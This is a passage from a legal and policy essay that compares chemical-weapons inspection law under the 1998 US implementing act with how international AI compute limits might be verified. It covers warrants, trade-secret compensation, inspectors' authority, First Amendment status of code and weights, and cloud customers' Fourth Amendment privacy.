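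A rival would presumably be just as careful with intelligence about an American company. But if it withheld its source, a judge would not have the account of how the informant knows that is needed under *Gates*. A diplomat might accept "We are confident that training is under way," but that should not be enough for a judge, particularly from a competitor that would like to see inside the building.

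The 1998 Act makes this worse. As GPO publishes it, the notice to the owner of a challenged site must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accuser gave, and the government applies for the warrant only after sending that notice. The company could read the accusation before any judge did, and might work out who had talked. An AI implementing act should let the judge see more than the company does, at least until the search is over. The accuser would still face some risk, because if the case came to trial, the defence would ask how the government had obtained its warrant.

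The American government might also not want the warrant, since the company could be a national leader in AI and the accuser a strategic rival. Officials could file a weak application, lose, and then blame the Constitution. Paragraph 41 forbids using the clause to conceal a violation, but outsiders would struggle to tell a half-hearted application from a sincere one that failed. An AI act could reduce the temptation by requiring prosecutors to check a list of records, such as chip sales and electricity use, and to give the inspectors a summary of what they found. It could also assign the task to an office that doesn't promote the AI industry.

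### What could disappear in five days

For an undeclared site, the Convention allows up to 120 hours between when the government learns the location and when inspectors enter. The State Department decides when to tell the owner, so the company might not have the full five days, but it could remove or destroy evidence in much less time. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the company could send them abroad in under half an hour, and it could delete the training logs even faster.

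Exit monitoring would do little to stop this, because it covers vehicles leaving by land, air and water but not data cables. An employee could also carry the weights out on a drive in a pocket, since the inspectors may not search people who leave.

The chips would be harder to hide. Eight thousand H100s fill about 1,000 servers, each weighing roughly 130 kilograms. Moving them would take several trucks, which inspectors could record and check. The suspect also could not alter or delete the electricity company's records. Five days later, inspectors might well find a large undeclared cluster and no trace of what it had computed, which is another reason to make having an undeclared cluster an offence in itself.

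Congress could also let a judge order the company to preserve its data, or cut the building's outside connections, while officials prepare the warrant application. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), where police kept a man out of his home so he couldn't destroy his marijuana while they got a warrant. But the police already had probable cause, and the wait lasted about two hours. Cutting off a data center for days based on a foreign accusation would be much harder to defend. An order to preserve data would be less intrusive, though a company already hiding a training run might ignore it.

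Where officials do have probable cause, an AI act should restore the emergency exception that the 1998 Act left out. If an employee reported that colleagues were wiping the servers, the FBI could enter without waiting for a judge.

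## Company secrets and foreign inspectors

Inspectors who enter a plant under a warrant can still learn its secrets. An inspector checking for mustard agent may walk past a reactor whose temperature, pressure and catalyst took the company years to work out, and may come from a country whose own firms would like to know these details. The Convention and the 1998 Act therefore limit what inspectors see, and the Act makes the US government pay if a secret gets out anyway. This arrangement is workable for a chemical company but suits an AI developer less well, because anyone who copies the model weights has the finished product.

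### Agreeing in advance what inspectors may see

A facility agreement is between the US government and the OPCW, and the company is not a party to it. Under the Act, the agreement must list which areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples inspectors may examine and which they may not. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also calls for detailed terms on instruments, the analysis of samples and the storage of confidential papers at the site.

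The Justice Department told the Senate in 1996 that every Schedule 1 site would need an agreement. A Schedule 2 site needs one unless its owner and the Technical Secretariat agree to do without it. Owners of lower-risk sites can ask for one.

The government must notify a company before drafting an inspection agreement for its site and, if the company asks, let it help prepare for the negotiations. The company may also watch the talks as far as practicable. A firm whose most valuable process runs in one building can therefore argue for keeping inspectors out of that building before any of them arrive. The Justice Department expected such agreements to make owners more willing to consent to inspections. But a company that wants to cheat also knows which rooms inspectors will not enter.

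Managed access protects secrets during the visit. For challenge inspections, Part X of the Verification Annex allows staff to put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. A pesticide maker could cover its control panel and let inspectors swab the pipes. The test would show whether the plant had made nerve agent without revealing how it makes pesticide.

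Another method lets inspectors enter a fixed number of rooms that they choose. If they pick 10 rooms out of 100, they have a 10% chance of finding illegal work confined to one room, but about a 90% chance if the work fills 20 rooms. The method therefore weakens verification slightly against a large weapons program and greatly against a small one.

Under the confidentiality annex, a government can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but it must still demonstrate compliance. This applies to any inspection. Australia's implementing law has a separate section on managed access (Federal Register of Legislation, 1994), while the American system leaves more of the detail to the treaty and to facility agreements.

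### Closed records, American laboratories and official escorts

The U.S. Code bars inspectors, "unless required by the Convention", from seeing records on finance, pricing, sales and marketing, personnel, research, patents, and compliance with environmental and workplace-safety rules. Inspectors can still see shipment records, because they need them to compare what a plant made with what it sent out.

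Most of these exclusions do little to hinder inspections. An inspector can check a declaration of 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol without knowing its price. Excluding research and environmental records is a bigger problem, since a laboratory notebook or a record of unusual waste could reveal undeclared work. Inspectors can argue that such records fall under the exception for whatever the Convention requires, but the company can dispute this.

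Samples can also reveal secrets, since traces of a catalyst or by-product may show a competitor how a plant runs its process. The Act lets the owner decide who takes a sample and forbids sending any sample to a laboratory outside the United States. The Senate had made the same ban a condition for approving the Convention.

This protection weakens verification. If a test in an American laboratory clears an American plant, other governments have to trust a laboratory on the territory of the state under inspection. The Convention doesn't ban sending samples abroad, and a country with something to hide could copy the American ban. A better rule would have limited what a foreign laboratory could test for, as managed access does.

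The Act requires an FBI agent to escort inspectors everywhere except at the plants where the government destroys its own chemical weapons. The agent can watch for spying, but an owner may see the agent as a criminal investigator who has come in without the usual evidence. The escorts were also a real expense. In 1999 Congress required the State Department to reimburse the FBI for up to $2 million of its costs over two years.

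Barring environmental and workplace-safety officials from inspections protects companies from unrelated fines, but it also excludes people who know chemical plants well. The protection is incomplete because the Act requires the government to share confidential inspection information with other agencies for enforcing "any other law", so a regulator who could not attend might still learn what the team found.

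The President can also object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the decision. The Act requires him to give great weight to a reasonable belief that someone has terrorist links, has committed a serious crime, or threatens national security or the country's "economic well-being". The economic ground could cover an inspector with ties to a foreign competitor, or almost anyone from a rival country. Other governments have the same right to object to American inspectors.

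The Defense Department may also help an owner prepare a site for inspection, and small businesses and certain low-risk producers do not have to pay for this help.

### What binds the inspectors

The confidentiality annex requires inspectors to ask only for what they need and not to record information unrelated to compliance. Their reports may contain only relevant facts. Sensitive photographs and plans may stay locked up at the plant. Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave, but the general duty not to disclose secrets has no time limit.

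If someone breaks these rules, the Director-General investigates and can impose discipline. The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets out the investigation procedure and the rules for a commission that settles disputes over leaks. But under the annex, the organisation itself is not liable for a leak by its staff.

American law is harsher on paper, with up to five years in prison for current and former federal officials who willfully disclose protected information that they got through their jobs. The Act extends this to employees of the Technical Secretariat. However, inspectors have immunity from national courts. The Director-General may waive this immunity for a serious breach, and the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which worked out the organisation's rules before the treaty took effect, had to consider what would happen if several countries then claimed the right to try the same person.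 An inspector who had gone home to a government that wanted the secret might never face an American court.

### When the government has to pay for a leak

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing pesticide test data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use them when considering competitors' products.

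The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto handed over the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out how the agency would use companies' data, and a company that applied under those terms accepted them in return for permission to sell its product. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could get compensation but not an order to stop the disclosure.

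The 1998 Act contains a promise of confidentiality like the earlier one. It exempts confidential business information from the public's right to see government records and punishes officials who leak it. If the government published a company's secrets anyway, the company would have a good legal claim against it.

This scheme is harder to apply when a foreign inspector steals a company's secrets. In his 1998 essay, Yoo warned that the victim would have nobody to sue. The inspector does not work for the United States, so the ordinary law on suing the federal government would not apply, and the treaty protects the inspector from claims under state law.

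Section 6713 of title 22 closes this gap by treating inspectors' actions under the Convention as actions the United States took for a public purpose. The government may therefore owe compensation if an inspector steals a secret. The section also allows claims for other wrongful harm, such as damage to equipment. The government cannot defend itself with sovereign immunity, the rule that people cannot sue a government without its consent.

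A large claim for a stolen secret goes through these steps:

1. The company tells the State Department, as National Authority, at least a year before it files the claim in the Court of Federal Claims.
2. During that year, the department seeks redress through diplomacy and other means.
3. In court, the company must present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody answers it, that an inspector or OPCW official caused the loss.
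4. The burden of proof then shifts, and the government has to disprove the claim.

The judge considers how valuable and significant the information was, whether others could already get it, whether it included patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

Suppose inspectors visit the imaginary Texas plant, and eight months later a foreign competitor starts using the same unusual catalyst. If the company can show that an inspector saw the catalyst and had links to the competitor, the government may have to prove that the competitor got it some other way. The evidence would be in the competitor's files, which American officials may have no power to search. The rule strongly favors the company, but without it the company would have to prove what a foreign inspector with immunity did after leaving the country.

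Compensation does not answer every constitutional objection. Some supporters of the Convention had proposed that victims of an unconstitutional inspection should get money instead of a court order to stop it. Rotunda replied that the ban on uncompensated takings is the only constitutional guarantee that money can satisfy, so paying for an unreasonable search does not make it reasonable.

The Act also tries to recover the government's money from whoever caused the loss. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on American bank loans, and the President must block the inspector's property in the United States. Foreign companies that knowingly helped with the leak face the same sanctions. A government that encouraged it loses American arms sales and most aid for at least five years, unless the President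 waives this for national security. Full repayment can end any of these sanctions early. Leakers and people who trade in stolen secrets also lose the right to enter the country, as do their spouses and young children.

The Act requires the President to send congressional committees a yearly report on inspections, in classified and unclassified versions, so that Congress can see whether the protections work. The report must describe any possible industrial espionage or misconduct by inspectors, name those who claim to have lost trade secrets, and say what the government did about it. The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports, so it is much easier to find out how the protections are supposed to work than whether a company has ever needed them. Even many years of reports without a claim would be limited evidence that no secrets were stolen, because a company may not notice a theft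 or may not want its customers to know it suspects one.

### Can a foreign inspector hold federal power?

Yoo's main objection concerned the inspectors' authority to search at all. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lower-ranking officers. OPCW inspectors go through none of these procedures. Yoo argued as follows:

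1. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that people who exercise significant authority under federal law must have a constitutional appointment.
2. Federal law gives the inspectors access to private property and punishes anyone who obstructs them.
3. Choosing sites and searching them for violations is significant authority, much like that of federal agents.
4. No American official appoints the inspectors or can dismiss them.
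5. Their searches are therefore constitutionally suspect.

He was worried about accountability, because voters who dislike how the FBI conducts searches can punish the President but have no power over the Technical Secretariat.

The Department of Justice had rejected this kind of argument in a May 1996 memorandum. It noted that the Court in *Buckley* was writing about an "appointee" with significant authority, and concluded that the clause covers only people with jobs in the federal government, not members of international bodies who do not represent the United States. The department relied partly on *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), in which a private merchant helped reappraise imported goods after a customs dispute. The appraisal bound both the importer and the government, yet the Court held that the merchant was not an officer.

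Yoo answered that Congress could then escape the clause by giving federal powers to outsiders. For example, it could have given the Federal Election Commission's job, which was at issue in *Buckley*, to a private campaign group such as Common Cause. This is a good objection to the government's theory. Yoo is less convincing when he says the appraiser in *Auffmordt* had only a ministerial or advisory role, since the appraisal was final. A better distinction is that the appraiser, a merchant, worked on a single case, while an inspector does the job for years.

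The Justice Department later gave up part of its theory. *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause*, its 2007 opinion, says that someone can hold a federal office without being a federal employee. The position must carry some of the federal government's sovereign power and must be "continuing", which excludes most temporary assignments. An inspector's job is probably continuing, but whether its power is federal is less clear. Under the opinion, people who get their authority from an American state are not federal officers, and one could say the same of people who get it from a treaty organisation. The opinion leaves open what other limits apply when Congress gives power to people outside the government.

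The 1998 Act addresses Yoo's objection better than either opinion does. He complained that no American official could review the OPCW's choice of site, apart from an optional warrant procedure. Under the Act, the National Authority must authorize every inspection. If the owner refuses, a judge must approve the search, and American officials carry out the warrant. The inspectors decide what to look at within those limits, but they cannot force entry or arrest anyone. A court would therefore probably uphold the arrangement, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

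Yoo also suggested repairing the system by relying more on the owner's consent, which the Act does, or by barring prosecutors from using what inspectors found. Barring that evidence would make it harder to convict a company caught making nerve agent.

The objection would be stronger against an AI agreement that permanently stationed foreign monitors in data centers, especially if they could order a company to stop a training run. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a possible way around it. Citing *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it notes that outsiders may be able to help choose an officer if the proper American authority makes the final decision. A department head could appoint inspectors from a list supplied by the international body, but other governments might then doubt the inspectors' independence. It would be simpler to have the foreign inspectors only observe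 and report, and have American officials give any orders.

### A stolen process and a stolen model

If an inspector steals a cheaper way to make pesticide and sells it to a competitor, the competitor still has to build or convert a plant, hire engineers and obtain permits. Meanwhile, the company that owned the secret can estimate its lost sales, and courts can block imports of the product. The company may not recover everything, but money is a reasonable substitute for what it lost.

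A competitor who obtains model weights can use the model as soon as it has enough chips to run it. A judge setting damages would have to choose between very different figures. The 90-day training run in the earlier example, on 25,000 H100s, would cost about $108 million in computing, and a court could award that as the price of replacing the model. That figure leaves out researchers' salaries and failed experiments, and the developer may also have lost a lead worth far more. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an equally capable model would cost only $18 million to train a year later.

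Copying would also be harder to prove. An unusual catalyst in a competitor's plant is a clue that someone copied it, but AI developers often reach similar capabilities independently within months, so a competitor's strong new model would be weak evidence of copying. The model's weights could settle the question, but the competitor would not hand them over. The year's wait before a lawsuit would also do much more harm in AI, where a model can be out of date before the case begins.

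A thief can also retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Section 6713 would compensate the developer but not the victims of those attacks. A leak could defeat the purpose of the agreement by giving a dangerous model to a country that had promised not to build one. In this respect, the weights of a frontier model are more like a weapon design than a pesticide recipe. Compensation could cover part of the developer's loss but could not make the model secret again.

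The threat of sanctions would do little to deter a thief working for a major power. The United States already bars arms sales to China and restricts its access to advanced chips, so threatening to cut off either would add little. The government's own liability could also weaken inspections. If one leak could cost the Treasury billions of dollars, officials would have a reason to keep inspectors away from the most important models.

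An AI act should still offer compensation, because developers will be more willing to cooperate if they have some protection against loss. But its main safeguard would have to be keeping the weights away from inspectors.

### Which checks need the weights or code?

Many useful checks require neither company secrets nor foreign inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect banned training runs or data centers. Five need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The others require access to data centers, chip factories or AI developers, or depend on special features in the chips. Only inspections of developers would normally involve reading code.

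The table sorts some possible checks by how much they would expose.

| Check | What inspectors need | Main secret at risk |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a site have? | Access to the server halls and purchase records | Layout and capacity |
| How hard are the chips working? | Power readings or chip activity logs | Timing and size of projects |
| Does a declared training run match its records? | Training logs, and perhaps a partial rerun | Training methods |
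| What can the model do? | Answers to test questions | Unreleased capabilities |
| Does the developer use a banned method? | Code and technical staff | Training methods |

Inspectors can sometimes verify that a site has stayed under a limit on training computation just by counting its chips. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use for training. Five hundred of them running at that rate for 90 days would perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations and the chips had no fast connection to other sites, inspectors would know without seeing any code that no run there had exceeded the limit during those 90 days.

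At a larger site, neither the chip count nor the power bill shows what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs in order to detect an unauthorized training run in a data center.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring as the main check, with visits as a backup. Its study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. The paper proposes a network that would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services with information that companies volunteer.

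A historical example shows how much inspectors can learn from outside a site. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that the trucks leaving it carried no banned missiles. They did not need to learn how the factory built the missiles it was allowed to make. AI inspectors could similarly check how much computing a site does without learning how its models work.

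This approach suits limits on compute much better than limits on capability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. They overstate the contrast with chemicals, since Convention inspectors also deal with ingredients that have ordinary uses. But a swab can identify nerve agent residue, while no simple test of a server shows whether the model on it can design a weapon, so someone has to run the model to find out.

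### Keeping the weights in the building

Inspectors can test a model without having a copy of it. The developer runs the model on its own machines, and the inspectors supply the questions and receive only the answers. However, the developer might substitute a less dangerous model. To prevent this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends. This short code would change if anyone altered the weights, but it would not reveal them. Trusted equipment would then check that the model answering the questions had the same fingerprint.

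A similar method could check a training run. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 copies of the model at intervals during training and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each. The inspectors later pick ten intervals at random, and a sealed computer at the site repeats them and reports whether the results match. If the developer had falsified a fifth of the intervals, the check would have an 89% chance of detecting it. Repeating ten intervals, or 1% of the work, would cost about $1.1 million for the $108 million run.

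This is a form of managed access, like letting inspectors choose rooms. But small rounding differences can keep an honest rerun from matching exactly, so the rules would have to allow some error without leaving room to cheat. The company would also have to trust that the sealed computer won't leak its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the company hasn't tampered with it. A perfect match would show that the declared run was honest, but it wouldn't rule out an undeclared run elsewhere.

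The weights are easier to guard during a visit because they are so large. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up two terabytes. If the site limited all outgoing data to one megabit per second, a thief could send only 43 gigabytes during a 96-hour inspection, or about 2% of the file. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would raise that to about 9%. The site would also have to stop inspectors from bringing in storage devices, and stop the developer's own staff from smuggling out a copy and blaming the inspectors.

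Training methods are much harder to protect because an inspector who reads the code may remember an important idea without copying anything. In this respect, code review is more like a visit to a chemical plant. Compensation might work better for leaked methods, since a competitor would still have to pay for its own training run. An AI act could delay code review until less intrusive checks had raised a specific doubt.

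The risk grows when inspectors change jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits staff to seven years of service. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would keep training people whom frontier developers want to hire. A temporary ban on working for competitors would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder unless the inspectorate paid much more.

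The choice of inspectors may matter most. The same researchers found that 95% of the inspection mechanisms in two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors. If the United States and China followed that pattern, each would admit the other government's employees to its leading AI companies. An independent inspectorate would be safer, but its inspectors would still be citizens of particular countries, and the OPCW's secrecy rules have no sure way to punish an inspector whose own government ordered the theft of company secrets.

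## Speech, code and customers' data: objections that chemical plants did not raise

A chemical company could object that inspectors intruded on its property, but nobody argued that storing a chemical such as thiodiglycol was speech. AI developers can make a speech argument, because they write code and their models produce text. Many also rent their chips from data centers, so an inspector who enters one may see files belonging to customers who are not present.

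### Is a model speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how US courts would treat a law that required a license to train or release AI models. Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement to limit training compute, so he has an interest in finding rules that would survive a lawsuit. Their argument about code runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects code that people use to communicate ideas to other people.
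2. Engineers write training algorithms as readable text, which they discuss, refine and teach.
3. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one. The weights are instructions to a machine.
4. The First Amendment therefore probably protects the algorithms but not the weights.

The first premise comes from the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and objected to needing a government license to share it. In 1999 federal appeals judges held that his source code, the version people read, was a form of expression. They did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs. The opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case.

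A newer decision supports the conclusion about weights but complicates the one about algorithms. New Jersey restricts giving unlicensed people code that a 3D printer could use to make a gun. Defense Distributed, which distributes such code, sued and lost. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) accepts that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use," as quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026). According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the company had to state facts showing that the regulated use of the code communicated ideas, not just that a person wrote it.

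Under that test, the same algorithm can be speech in one setting and not in another. A developer communicates ideas when it publishes its training code for other engineers, but it is not obviously communicating anything when it runs that code on 25,000 chips, which is what a compute limit would restrict. The test also makes Mark and Scher's rule about weights look too simple, since researchers who publish weights so that others can study how models work might be able to show an expressive use.

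It is not settled whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to count as protected speech, and in August 2026 Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide. Even a win would not make code immune from regulation. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including a ban on programs that break the copy protection on films.

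Mark and Scher treat a model's output separately. They argue that a person who uses a model to write something intends to convey a message, and that readers can understand it even if the model distorts it. The text is therefore probably the user's protected speech. They doubt that a court would give the model rights of its own, because companies have speech rights only as associations of people.

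### Would a license restrain speech?

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher argue that a license for AI models could still survive:

1. If models are speech, a required license is an administrative prior restraint.
2. Courts allow such a restraint if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.
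3. An AI licensing law could include all four.
4. A rule that ignores content and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need them.
5. A license would therefore probably be lawful even if the First Amendment protects models.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with the kind of license they describe, which requires a developer to demonstrate that its model is safe before it can proceed. If neither side can prove its case, a safety regulator would want to refuse the license, but a court applying the safeguard would side with the developer. Congress could reduce the conflict by making the developer supply the evidence and the agency defend any refusal before a judge, but the developer would still win if the evidence was inconclusive.

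Mark and Scher concede that a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of what the model writes. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help with biological weapons. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, even without proof that an attack was near. But they admit that some judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract.

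A limit on training compute avoids most of this because it applies regardless of what the model writes. The government would then need to show only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. Developers could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Only a few large publishers paid the tax, because the first $100,000 of supplies was exempt. A compute limit would likewise restrict what a few large companies need to produce text. The best reply is that Minnesota taxed only publications, whereas a compute limit can cover every kind of AI training, including models of proteins or the weather. An implementing act that singled out language models would be easier to challenge.

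### Keeping research secret

A compute limit weakens as researchers find ways to train with less, so a government might also want to keep some methods secret. The 1998 Act contains no comparable control on publishing chemistry. Mark and Scher consider this much harder to defend than a license:

1. The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.
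2. Labelling research as secret does not stop a newspaper or journal from printing it, so the government would have to enforce the label.
3. An order against publication is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.
4. The government can overcome that presumption only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.
5. Speculation about future AI does not meet that standard.

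Mark and Scher conclude that such a scheme would need hard evidence of danger. The standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. They attribute the wording to the whole Court, but it comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, so the standard is a little more open to argument than they suggest.

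Their main example of a successful restraint is a 1979 case in which a trial judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. An AI research paper would be harder to suppress on the same grounds, because a judge would need evidence about that particular paper, and a method that cuts training costs is usually as useful for harmless models as for dangerous ones.

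### Reports to the government

The First Amendment also limits how far the government can make people speak, which matters for declarations. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) applies the test from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, under which the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome.

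A report that a customer used 4,000 chips for 60 days passes easily. Lu is more doubtful about a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have made cloud providers report some foreign customers' training runs. Because the rule covered models that could help with malicious cyber activity, providers would have had to judge what a model might do. Anthropic has suggested that developers report how well people oversee their AI agents. If Congress required such reports, they would raise the same problem.

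Chemical declarations stay within this limit because they cover quantities, dates and uses. An AI act could require facts of the same kind and leave judgments about danger to officials.

### Other people's files in a rented data center

Inspectors at a chemical plant mostly see the plant's own records. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google stores its customers' code and data, which it often cannot read. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the only key. They can also use confidential computing, in which the chip prevents the provider from seeing the work even while it runs.

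Lu argues that monitoring through these providers could violate the customers' Fourth Amendment rights:

1. The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company that searches on the government's behalf.
2. A law that made providers look inside customers' training jobs could turn them into government agents, because they have no clear business reason of their own to look.
3. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private.
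4. Using a cloud provider gives up privacy in usage records, but not in encrypted content.
5. The main providers' terms of service probably do not amount to consent to such searches.
6. Forcing providers to disclose encrypted content may therefore be an unconstitutional search, while forcing them to report usage probably is not.

Cases about images of child sexual abuse support the second premise. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Similar reasoning would apply to an AI act that required providers to report suspicious training they already knew about, but not to one that ordered them to look for it.

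The third premise is more open to dispute. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no constitutional right to keep others from reading it. Lu answers that an encryption key works more like a lock, since nobody can work it out from general knowledge. The lock is the better comparison for a company that has paid for confidential computing specifically to keep others out.

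Lu's conclusion needs one qualification. Even if inspecting a customer's files is a search, a valid warrant can authorize it.

### From bank records to Chatrie

The fourth premise depends on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records, and in 1979 to the telephone numbers a person dialed. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost everything in the cloud unprotected.

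In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to records of a robbery suspect's movements, which investigators had obtained from his phone companies without a warrant. It held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed so much and because nobody can carry a phone without creating them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court called this holding "narrow" and kept the doctrine.

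The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) goes further. After a man stole $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, the police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of it. Google first produced anonymous records for 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine users and then to three, and obtained the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

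On June 29, 2026, the Court held that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and came from Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to ask whether the data were Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

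*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's argument about content. Kagan compared the location records to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Code and training data on a rented server fit that description. They also fit Gorsuch's approach because, as Lu found, the large providers' contracts leave customers in control of their data.

But Kagan's reasoning is about private lives and the ordinary things people do on phones, so it doesn't readily extend to a company that rents thousands of chips. Courts also allow businesses less privacy than households. It would overstate *Chatrie* to say that it protects every record of a training run, and the case gives little reason to think that the number of chips a customer rents is now private.

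### One job, three requests

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. A medical AI company rents 4,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 60 days, and an inspector asks the provider about the job.

The inspector first asks for its size and power use. The provider's records show 4,000 chips drawing about 5.6 megawatts. The customer has little basis to object, because the provider needs these figures to run its business, much as a telephone company needs the numbers its customers dial. The provider itself can object, as the Los Angeles hotelkeepers did when the police demanded their guest registers. A law requiring the report would meet that objection if it let the provider challenge the demand in court before facing a penalty.

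The figures are not enough to determine whether the job is legal. At the 40% efficiency assumed in earlier examples, it would use about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. At the chips' top speed in low-precision arithmetic, it could use 4 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit.

The customer's Fourth Amendment objection begins to matter when the inspector asks for the code. The cloud provider probably cannot consent for the customer. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, and the provider is in much the same position. The government would need the customer's consent or a warrant. An administrative warrant might be enough if a neutral rule had selected the job for inspection, but the act should give the customer notice and a chance to object.

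The government must also comply with the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the type of information, before the government can make a cloud provider hand it over. An AI act should state which of these each request needs, since a provider might otherwise have to break one law to obey the other.

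The free speech objection is weaker when applied to inspections. The code may be expressive, but showing it to an inspector in confidence does not stop the company from publishing or running it.

The objection is strongest if the inspector then asks for the training data. The files may contain the medical records of patients who have never heard of the cloud provider. A warrant for all the files would be hard to justify, because an inspector can estimate the compute without reading them. The inspector needs to verify only the number of model parameters and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

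### When the provider has no key

A warrant is of little use against a provider that cannot read the files. According to the Supreme Court, Google began storing location histories on users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*.

Congress could order providers to build a way around their customers' encryption. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech, because the code expresses the provider's commitment to privacy and an order to weaken it would force the provider to express the government's view instead. The order would then face strict scrutiny, and Lu thinks it would fail because it would expose every customer in order to find a few dangerous training runs. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the agency got in another way and the court never resolved the question.

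The New Jersey gun decision makes Lu's speech argument harder to win. A tool for opening customers' files sends instructions to a machine, and the provider would have to show that the tool also communicates an idea. The provider could also tell the public that it opposed the order. Lu's point about exposing every customer does not depend on the tool being speech, and is a good reason for Congress to reject such a rule even if courts would allow it.

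Ordering the customer to unlock the files would be simpler. A company cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a court could require it to produce its records in readable form. A researcher working alone might be able to refuse, at least where unlocking the files would itself be incriminating.

### Checks that leave the files closed

The easiest check to defend is a report of the chips, hours and power a job used, taken from records the provider already keeps. That may be enough for small jobs, such as the earlier example of 500 chips.

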